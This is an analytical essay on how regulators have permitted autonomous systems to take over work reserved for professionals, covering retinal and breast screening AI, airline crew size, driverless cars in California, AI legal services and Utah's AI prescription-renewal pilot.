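In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the result is either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to read, the device gives neither result. In the trial, 33 people still had unreadable photographs after repeated attempts, and ten of them had diabetic retinopathy,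 so unreadable photographs are a good reason for a referral.

FDA's *DE NOVO CLASSIFICATION REQUEST FOR IDx-DR* created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, in the agency's middle risk class. Later makers could seek clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already in the category. EyeArt was cleared in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another rival, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the original maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran at eight sites in 2023 to pair an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. Somewhat like a state's first scope law, the category has made the next request easier, but a new camera still required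 new trial patients and new thresholds.

IDx-DR's maker also accepts liability by contract for mistakes in diagnoses that no professional has reviewed. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". Without it, a clinic would be liable for a diagnosis that nobody on its staff was qualified to check. But the contract protects the clinic only as long as the company can pay, and other companies don't have to offer the same terms.

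Payment for autonomous retinal reading came later than permission. American billing codes have covered it since 2021, and Medicare set a national price in 2022. By the maker's count, more than 1,000 clinics have used the system, which is modest after eight years in a country where more than 30 million people have diagnosed diabetes. As with the anesthesia opt-outs, permission alone did not change much. A clinic also has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit the test into a visit.

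### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists for most women. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

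The researchers checked safety partway through the breast screening trial, when 80,033 women had taken part. Screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, with the same false-positive rate, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review. In the full trial, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

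Finding more cancers is not clearly good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for almost 106,000 women:

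| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, or a ratio of 1.20. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below that, so the result meets their test of non-inferiority. It doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The university's announcement leads with 12 percent fewer of them (82 compared with 93), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

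The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers found in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at a later screening round, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused trouble. Two years of follow-up can't show which cancers were which. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large and aggressive ones, which is encouraging, but the researchers present those counts only as a description.

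Many Swedish regions have already started using AI this way. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called the bar for starting "rather low", since a clinic mostly has to connect the software to its existing systems. A human still reads every woman's scan, so radiologists keep control of the diagnosis and mainly lose work they are too short-staffed to do.

No national screening program appears to let AI clear mammograms alone yet. MASAI can't show whether that would be safe, because a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring scans. *Performance across different versions* gives some idea of the risk, using past Norwegian screening data. The AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected. The other one in eight or so were in scans that MASAI would have left to a single radiologist. A screening program could reduce the risk by letting AI clear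 only scans with the very lowest scores, much as laboratories did with AutoPap.

A newer version of the same software gave its top score to 93.5 percent of those cancers. That is an improvement, but hospitals can now buy a program that differs from the one in the trial.

England started recruiting for a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million program that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

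### What the accepted evidence had in common

These machines use very different technologies, but their testers could all set up their tests in much the same way.

| Machine | Its one task | Possible outputs | How researchers checked it | What happens in doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Identify rhythms that a shock can treat | Shock or no shock | Experts classified the recorded rhythm | The rescuer continues CPR until paramedics arrive |
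| AutoPap | Pick out slides that need no human reading | Archive, or review with a rank | A further review settled disagreements | A cytotechnologist reads the slide |
| IDx-DR | Detect more than mild diabetic eye disease | Refer, or rescreen in 12 months | A reading center graded better images | Staff retake the photographs, then refer the patient |
| MASAI's AI | Estimate the risk of breast cancer | A score from 1 to 10, with marked areas | Diagnoses at screening and over the next two years | A second radiologist reads the scan |

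When a machine has a narrow task with few possible outputs, researchers can count every error. Regulators can tolerate many of these errors when the machine refers patients to a specialist, who will catch a false alarm. Missed disease is more serious, though later screening rounds can catch some of it. Defibrillators have no such backup, which is one reason to hold them to strict standards before anyone uses them.

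A regulator can also learn a lot about thousands of future installations from a device trial of 900 patients, because every copy of a locked program gives the same output for the same image. Clinicians vary, so nobody could assume that the next two nurse practitioners would do as well as the two in the Burlington trial. Photographs and patients will still vary from clinic to clinic, though, and any serious flaw will be in every copy of the program.

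A general language model, meaning one that can respond to almost any text, has no single task or fixed set of outputs. A user may ask it about a rash, a drug interaction and a divorce in the same conversation, and it can phrase each answer in countless ways. Some of its answers can be checked against known facts, but many can't. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes perceptual tasks, such as finding a tumor in an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns scattered information into possible diagnoses and a plan. Two good doctors may choose different plans for the same patient, so a trial has no obvious set of correct answers. The model can recommend seeing a doctor, but it has to identify the cases it can't handle, and a tester can't list them all in advance.

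These problems have more to do with testing than with ability, and a developer can remove several of them by restricting the model. For example, the developer can limit it to refills of approved drugs and allow it only to renew a prescription or send it to a physician. The developer can also freeze the version that went through the trial, although better models come out every few months.

The hardest part is still establishing what counts as a correct decision. Researchers could compare the system's decisions with those of a panel of physicians, much as Abràmoff's team used a reading center. The panel would probably agree on most renewals, but the patients most likely to be harmed are those it would disagree about, and a trial would need enough of them to produce useful results.

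## 1981 to 2026: pilots, drivers and lawyers

Laws outside medicine also reserve work for qualified people, and some regulators have let the work be done with fewer of them, or none. Large airliners once needed a third cockpit crew member as well as two pilots. Californians can now pay for a ride in a car with no driver, and in England a law firm uses AI to pursue unpaid debts. Aviation and road regulators had an advantage over medical boards because a crash is much harder to overlook than a late diagnosis.

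### From three in the cockpit to two

The third crew member on older airliners was usually a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and other systems while the pilots flew. After a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft in the 1940s, the pilots' and engineers' unions asked the government to require flight engineers. Most manufacturers and airlines objected, but in 1948 federal regulators required one on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

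Weight is easy to check but is a poor measure of a crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight limit for newer designs and required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could handle the work. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Many airlines kept the third crew member anyway because their contracts with pilots required it. United flew its 737s with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. When Wien, another airline, cut its 737 crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike in a dispute that lasted until 1979. Hospitals also kept physicians involved after governors opted out of Medicare's anesthesia rule, but mostly by choice.

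The argument came to a head in August 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the jet, for two pilots. The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), objected strongly. Boeing was about to build the larger 757 and 767 for two pilots too, so a lot of jobs and money depended on the outcome. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to settle the matter: a former head of the FAA, a NASA official with long experience of flying large jets, and an Air Force general.

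ALPA argued mainly that a third person gave an extra margin of safety, rather than that two-person crews were unsafe. It said the third person could help when something unexpected happened, such as a pilot collapsing or several systems failing in bad weather, and could also spot other aircraft. The manufacturers replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do could distract the pilots.

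*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) reviewed the studies each side had submitted. Boeing had found two-person crews safer. ALPA had found three-person crews safer on short and medium flights, but only by adding propeller aircraft with high accident rates to the two-person group. The task force itself then counted 230 accidents on scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980 and classed 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

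| Accident rate, 1971 to 1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large difference in the first row was the only statistically significant one, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries to passengers on Boeing 747s, which a different crew size would hardly have prevented. The last row favors three-person crews. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports, and the two-person jets flew shorter trips with more takeoffs and landings per hour. That is a good reason, but the answer still depended heavily on the choice of denominator.

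The published rates also imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to about 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The task force also read the investigators' files on all 74 accidents to learn whether another person would have helped, but none of the investigations had considered crew size.

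Other evidence gave the union some support. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. Among three-person crews that reported a near collision and had noticed the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37 percent of cases. That is close to what we would expect if all three looked out of the window equally well, since each would then be first about a third of the time. We also can't tell from this figure how often the other two would have missed the aircraft altogether.

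The task force concluded that the two groups had "statistically indistinguishable" safety records, and therefore that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because nobody had set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall in safety that would be acceptable. But jets with two-person crews had already made more than 19 million departures, and the FAA had tested crew workload on the new aircraft in flight. The task force judged that adding a third crew member to the DC-9-80 or the coming Boeings "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

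By 1981, two-person crews flew 42 percent of scheduled airline departures, so the task force had a record to examine. That record existed because the FAA had changed its rule for new aircraft designs in 1965, while older and larger jets kept their flight engineers. Supporters of independent nurse practitioners had no record on that scale.

Pilots' opinions mostly depended on the crew size they were used to. Those used to three-person crews doubted that two people were as safe, while those used to two-person crews saw no difference. ALPA eventually accepted the two-person cockpit, a decision that its *Aviation's Safeguard* presents as a response to rigorous testing. The union now uses the episode to argue for keeping the second pilot.

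### Why one pilot has proved harder

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to approve a more limited step, according to Travel Tomorrow. Two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one could fly alone while the other slept. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on long flights. Some airlines hoped to start as early as 2027. In January 2025, EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

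That June a Dutch and German research team gave EASA its findings in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The team drew on interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments. It compared one pilot in the cruise with two, emergency by emergency, and concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

They gave three main reasons, the first being that a pilot may fall ill. Sudden and complete incapacitation is very rare, with a probability of about one in a million among older airline pilots, but more than half of all incapacitations cannot be predicted at a medical examination. In one simulation, a colleague in the next seat took 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart-rate sensors are less accurate than a colleague, especially when the pilot is confused but still conscious. Software could look for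 strange inputs, but a pilot may have no reason to touch anything for hours during the cruise.

People think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem at once. The experimenters told pilots who had been resting to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews found this hard to obey during an emergency, particularly when the captain was the one waking up. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

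The third reason is that pilots constantly check each other's work. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back and they went through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers knew of nothing that could check them all. (There is also a humbler problem. Healthy pilots go about two hours between visits to the toilet, and the planned solo period was two and a half.)

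EASA then paused the work. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants new cockpit technology and more research before going further. The manufacturers had not given Rutten's team details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the findings apply to current cockpits and don't show that a better one would fail.

The burden of proof has also moved since 1981. Reagan's task force asked whether a third person would make flying safer, and could not find that one did. EASA asks whether one pilot would be as safe as two, and applicants have to prove it without any airline flights as evidence. Europe lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes while the other stays in the next seat.

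The stricter test is partly justified. Removing the flight engineer left two people who could each fly the aircraft and correct the other, but removing one of them leaves nobody to notice that the remaining pilot has made a mistake or passed out. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from this step unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they saw no sign of that. Unions are well organized against the change, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers joining the pilots' campaign.

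American regulators have recently moved in the opposite direction for some small jets. For 40 years the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two pilots. In September 2026 it withdrew the exemptions, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The exemptions required special training, and the FAA found "widespread noncompliance" with their terms (quoted in Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

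### California takes the driver out in stages

In 2012, California's legislature let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) write the rules for self-driving cars, so each later step needed a regulation or a permit but no new vote by the legislature.

| Stage | Who is in control | What the company has to show or report |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver, from 2014 | A trained employee at the wheel, ready to take over | Collisions within ten days, and every year the number of times the driver had to take over or the system gave up control |
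| Driverless testing, from 2018 | The car, with a remote link to the company | The same reports, plus a plan for dealing with police and firefighters and notice to local governments |
| Public deployment, from 2018 | The car, within the places and conditions on its permit | Test results and evidence that the car can drive safely in those conditions |
| Paid rides | The car | Regular trip and safety data, to a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission |

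Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received the first permit for driverless testing in October 2018. In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

The yearly count of takeovers, known as disengagements, was the most quoted of these figures and probably the least useful. A company could lower it by testing on easy roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The 2018 rules also required the count only for testing, so a company reported less of this information to the DMV once its cars were carrying the public. A federal order has required crash reports since 2021.

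Cruise lost its driverless permits just over three weeks after one crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended the permits on October 24, citing the danger to the public. It also said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars, because officials had not learned about the dragging when they first met with the company. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

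The DMV could hardly keep relying on a company's reports after concluding that the company had left out the worst part of the accident, even though a human driver had started it and few people would have predicted what the car did next. A nurse practitioner's board can question the nurse, the patient and any colleagues who were there, but when a driverless car is involved, most of the evidence belongs to the company that built it.

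Waymo kept expanding and now has by far the best safety record to cite. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Injury crashes are common enough that chance can't explain a gap of that size. The comparison itself is less certain, because people don't report many minor crashes and Waymo has to estimate how often humans would have crashed on the same roads. Even if its method somewhat favors its own cars, a large advantage would remain.

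Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers would have caused only about three over that distance, since they kill someone roughly once in every 80 million miles. The same problem kept anyone from settling the argument over nurse anesthetists.

California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11, 2026. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and Waymo had made corrections, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

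Waymo said the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. The ban therefore doesn't contradict its crash figures, which measure harm across all its driving. The DMV was worried about one kind of mistake the cars kept repeating in places where people work on foot beside fast traffic. A driver who had never hurt anyone but regularly drove through road closures would also eventually lose their license. Waymo's cars all run the same software, and the company paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although California's order didn't apply there. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts this as the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

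MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on city streets. On freeways, the company plans to keep testing with a trained specialist in the car, which in effect returns it to the 2014 stage for that type of road. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

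Some legislators want the law to require a human operator. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, with strong support from the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both and left the question to the DMV, which in 2025 proposed rules for testing heavy trucks without a driver. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance that year to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. A bill in Congress would stop states from requiring a person in self-driving trucks that cross state lines. The unions argue for both jobs and safety, much as the pilots did, but they are defending a truck's only driver rather than one member of a crew.

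### Legal work without a lawyer

In most American states the supreme court decides who may practice law, so fights over scope of practice in law take place largely before judges. In 2012 Washington State's supreme court created a new profession, the limited license legal technician. Technicians could advise clients and prepare documents in family cases, such as divorces, without a lawyer's supervision. The court hoped they would help people who could not afford a lawyer.

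The technicians needed college courses, examinations and, at first, 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer to get a license that covered one field and initially did not let them speak for clients in court. The first technicians qualified in 2015. In June 2020, when only a few dozen had qualified, the court decided to stop licensing new ones, citing the program's cost and the small number of people interested. Those already licensed could keep working, and students who were far enough along got time to finish.

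No scandal or evidence of bad advice prompted the decision. Like the military's prescribing psychologists, the technicians were too few to spread the fixed costs or to have much political influence. The state bar paid for much of the program, and many of its members had never wanted it. Several other states, including Arizona and Colorado, have since licensed similar practitioners.

Utah's court tried a regulatory sandbox instead, an approach the state later used for medical AI. From August 2020, companies could apply to offer legal services in ways the usual rules prohibited, such as having owners who were not lawyers or using software or unlicensed staff to provide the services. The court's innovation office sorted applicants by risk and watched the riskier ones more closely. Companies had to report their services and complaints regularly. The office looked for three kinds of harm: clients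 getting a bad legal result, failing to use a legal right, or buying a service they did not need.

The office reported roughly one harm-related complaint for every several thousand services. Like the complaint counts for optometrists' lasers, that figure would miss harm that clients never notice, such as a badly drafted will. Many of the services also came from licensed lawyers whose firms merely had outside investors, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often advice from software or unlicensed people causes harm. The reports would be more useful if they gave the rate for each type of provider and included lawyers' reviews of a random sample of the work.

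The court first planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years. In 2024 it narrowed the sandbox to companies that offered something new and would serve Utah residents who lacked legal help, and many participants left.

England was already more permissive, because anyone there may give legal advice and the law reserves only certain activities, including the conduct of litigation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from a reminder letter to the papers for a small claims trial.

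The regulator kept the system's task narrow. The system may not propose case law, where language models are prone to invent precedents, and it needs the client's approval before each step. The firm must carry the same insurance as any other, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. One of its founders, the solicitor Philip Young, began by checking every output and planned to move to checking samples. Solicitors would then review work after it goes out instead of before. This would require no change in the law, since the rules make a solicitor responsible for each letter but don't require one to read it.

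Debt claims suit this arrangement well because the amount is usually on an invoice, the court uses standard forms, and the other side has a strong incentive to point out errors. A family case has none of these features, so Garfield may not be a good precedent for Washington's technicians or their software equivalents.

### Who could withdraw permission, and how fast

| Permission | Who could withdraw it | What happened |
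|---|---|---|
| Single-pilot Citations | The FAA, by notice | Ended after 40 years |
| Cruise's driverless cars | California's DMV | Suspended 22 days after the crash |
| Waymo on freeways | California's DMV | Banned six days after the construction incident |
| Legal technicians | Washington's Supreme Court | Closed to new entrants after eight years; license holders stayed |
| Utah's legal sandbox | Utah's Supreme Court | Extended, then narrowed after four years |
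| Garfield.Law | The Solicitors Regulation Authority | Authorized in 2025; the regulator can add conditions or shut a firm down |

The DMV moved fastest because it was dealing with a company's permit and could act before hearing the company's objections. Washington's court had complete authority over the technicians but let them keep their licenses because they had spent years qualifying for a job that existed nowhere else. A permit for software involves no one in that position, and although customers may come to depend on the service, they can usually take another taxi.

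Granting permission in stages also made it easier to withdraw part of it. California could take Waymo off freeways and leave its city service alone because the permit specified where the cars could drive. The DMV could therefore act on the problem without shutting down a service that gives more than half a million rides a week. If a permit covered everything a system could do, a regulator might hesitate to suspend it over one repeated error.

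Legal power to act quickly is of little use, though, if the regulator doesn't know what is going wrong. Other drivers can film a car that tries to pass the highway patrol, but nobody on the ground can see whether a pilot has completed the right training. The FAA needed a review to check whether anyone was following the rules before it could withdraw the Citation exemptions with a six-page notice.

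## 2024 to 2026: laws that require a human in medical AI, and the first exemptions

In September 2024, California passed one of the first laws requiring a human in the loop for medical AI. In October 2025, before several similar laws had taken effect, Utah signed an agreement that would eventually let an AI system renew prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one.

### What the laws ask of a person

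| Law | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, health insurance | January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary |
| Nevada, therapy | July 2025 | No AI system may provide mental health care, though therapists may use AI for administrative work |
| Illinois, therapy | August 2025 | A licensed professional must conduct the therapy and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts |
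| Texas, health insurance | September 2025 | No automated system may make a denial like those in California's law, even in part |
| Texas, diagnosis | September 2025 | A practitioner who uses AI to diagnose must review the records it creates |
| Oregon and California, titles | January 2026 | AI may not call itself a nurse (Oregon) or imply that a licensed person is giving the advice (California) |
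| Arizona, health insurance | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each such denial and use independent judgment |
| European Union, AI Act | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | People must be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems |

The insurance laws apply only to refusals, so an insurer may still let software approve treatment by itself. That makes sense when the patient's main risk is losing care, but wrongly approving a prescription may do more harm than wrongly refusing one.

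These laws also leave open how carefully the human must review each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if it was accurate, a physician had signed every rejection. California's law sets no minimum time for a review. State insurance law also doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and those employers cover more than half of Americans with insurance through work.

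Illinois and Nevada went further and reserved a whole task for people. In Illinois, a therapist may approve a plan that software has drafted, but the software may not conduct therapy with the client, even with the therapist's permission. Neither law clearly covers a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it as therapy, although many people use chatbots that way. The laws on titles are weaker still, because they don't stop software from doing the work. They do reduce patients' confusion about whom they are dealing with, which was one of the problems with Britain's physician associates.

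The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard it and stop the system. The article requires people to approve decisions in advance only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. A hospital could therefore comply while its software acted alone, as long as a competent person was watching and could step in.

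The article was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers have since postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### How Utah waived its rules

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox, separate from the one the state supreme court runs for legal services. The office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the office's first health agreements were with ElizaChat, which offers mental health support to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps dentists read X-rays.

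Doctronic, a company with a free medical chatbot and a network of telehealth physicians, asked to renew prescriptions. It signed an agreement with the AI office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that renewals began in December. The state announced the program on January 6, 2026.

Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the state's practice acts against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions, as long as the company kept to the terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed but still has "Draft" in its title. The division made a similar promise to any provider named as the prescriber on a renewal, provided that the provider does nothing else and never deals with the patient. The agreement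 did not change the practice acts themselves.

A physician's name is still on every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a physician approves each one either personally or through a protocol written for the AI system. Pharmacists give flu shots on much the same basis. Utah's version is unusual because the state has agreed not to discipline physicians for allowing their names on the AI's prescriptions. The same page describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract. Nobody's license is at risk if the AI renews the wrong drug, but patients can still sue, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself.

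A patient starts by proving their identity and photographing the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic then checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. Its chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

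The contract originally listed 192 drugs and excluded controlled substances. Most treat common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Some, including melatonin and vitamin C, are safe enough that Americans can buy them without a prescription. Others, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can cause fatal bleeding. The state later removed butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which controls irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

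### From 250 reviews to a sample

The contract moves from prospective to retrospective review in three stages:

| Stage | Which renewals a physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All those for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| 2 | All those for the next 1,000 patients | Afterward |
| 3 | Between 5 and 10 percent each month | Afterward |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the contract originally counted patients across all drugs. The office later amended the contract. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can leave the first stage, and the office must approve the move.

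This was a substantial improvement. Under the original terms, the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners after 250 patients renewed blood pressure pills, even if no reviewer had ever seen it handle a blood thinner. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to check well over 2,000 renewals before the system qualifies for the whole list.

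Even so, 250 cases is a small sample for finding rare errors. When a test of *n* cases finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious error could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 250 cases that is 1.2 percent, or one in 83. After another 1,000 cases without a serious error it falls to about one in 400, but by then the second-stage patients have already received their pills. The reviews can rule out frequent serious errors, but they can't show that the AI is as safe as a good family doctor, whose rate of serious error on routine renewals is presumably far lower than one in 400.

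The contract also set no minimum rate at which physicians had to agree with the AI before the next stage, though it required Doctronic to measure that rate.

### The first nine months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. News reports gave two figures, 91 and 97 percent, for how often physicians agreed with the renewals.

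Both figures are correct, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains how they came about. The first physician accepted 91 percent of the AI's renewals. In the other 9 percent, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The second physician usually thought the renewal had been fine, which brought the total to 97 percent. The figures imply that second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) also describes the higher figure as the share in which at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI.

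The lower figure is the better measure of agreement. Cases that the first physician accepted apparently did not get a second review, so second opinions could raise the total but not lower it. For the same reason, it is hard to assess the claim in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The claim may well be true, since the second physicians overruled so many of the first. A proper test would give two physicians the same random sample of cases, without showing either of them the AI's answer.

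The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. They sometimes asked for more, but they had no independent way to find out what a patient had forgotten to mention.

Physicians agreed with 69 percent of the AI's referrals and thought the other 31 percent were overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change would make the five months of results a less reliable guide to the system's later decisions.

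KUER, a Utah public radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data and published them in October 2026. From January through September, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the earlier 72 percent, so the earlier figure was probably a share of only the cases that reached a decision. Many requests may have failed sooner, for example because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up.

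The low total also slows the move from one stage to the next. With fewer than 600 renewals in all, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250.

Two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI in 13 cases flagged for safety concerns. That is a little over 2 percent, if nearly 600 renewals is the right comparison. Some of these disagreements may have been minor. The office had earlier rated cases where physicians and the AI differed as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst, but it relied on Doctronic's analysis. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

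Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but with fewer than 600 completed renewals, a serious problem could still affect as many as one patient in 200. There is even less evidence of benefit. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence on benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. It did have anecdotes about convenience, such as service in several languages and at night. The published figures do not yet show whether patients who used the service were more likely to keep taking their pills, which was the main reason for trying it.

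### The medical board objects

In a letter dated April 20, 2026, and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps.

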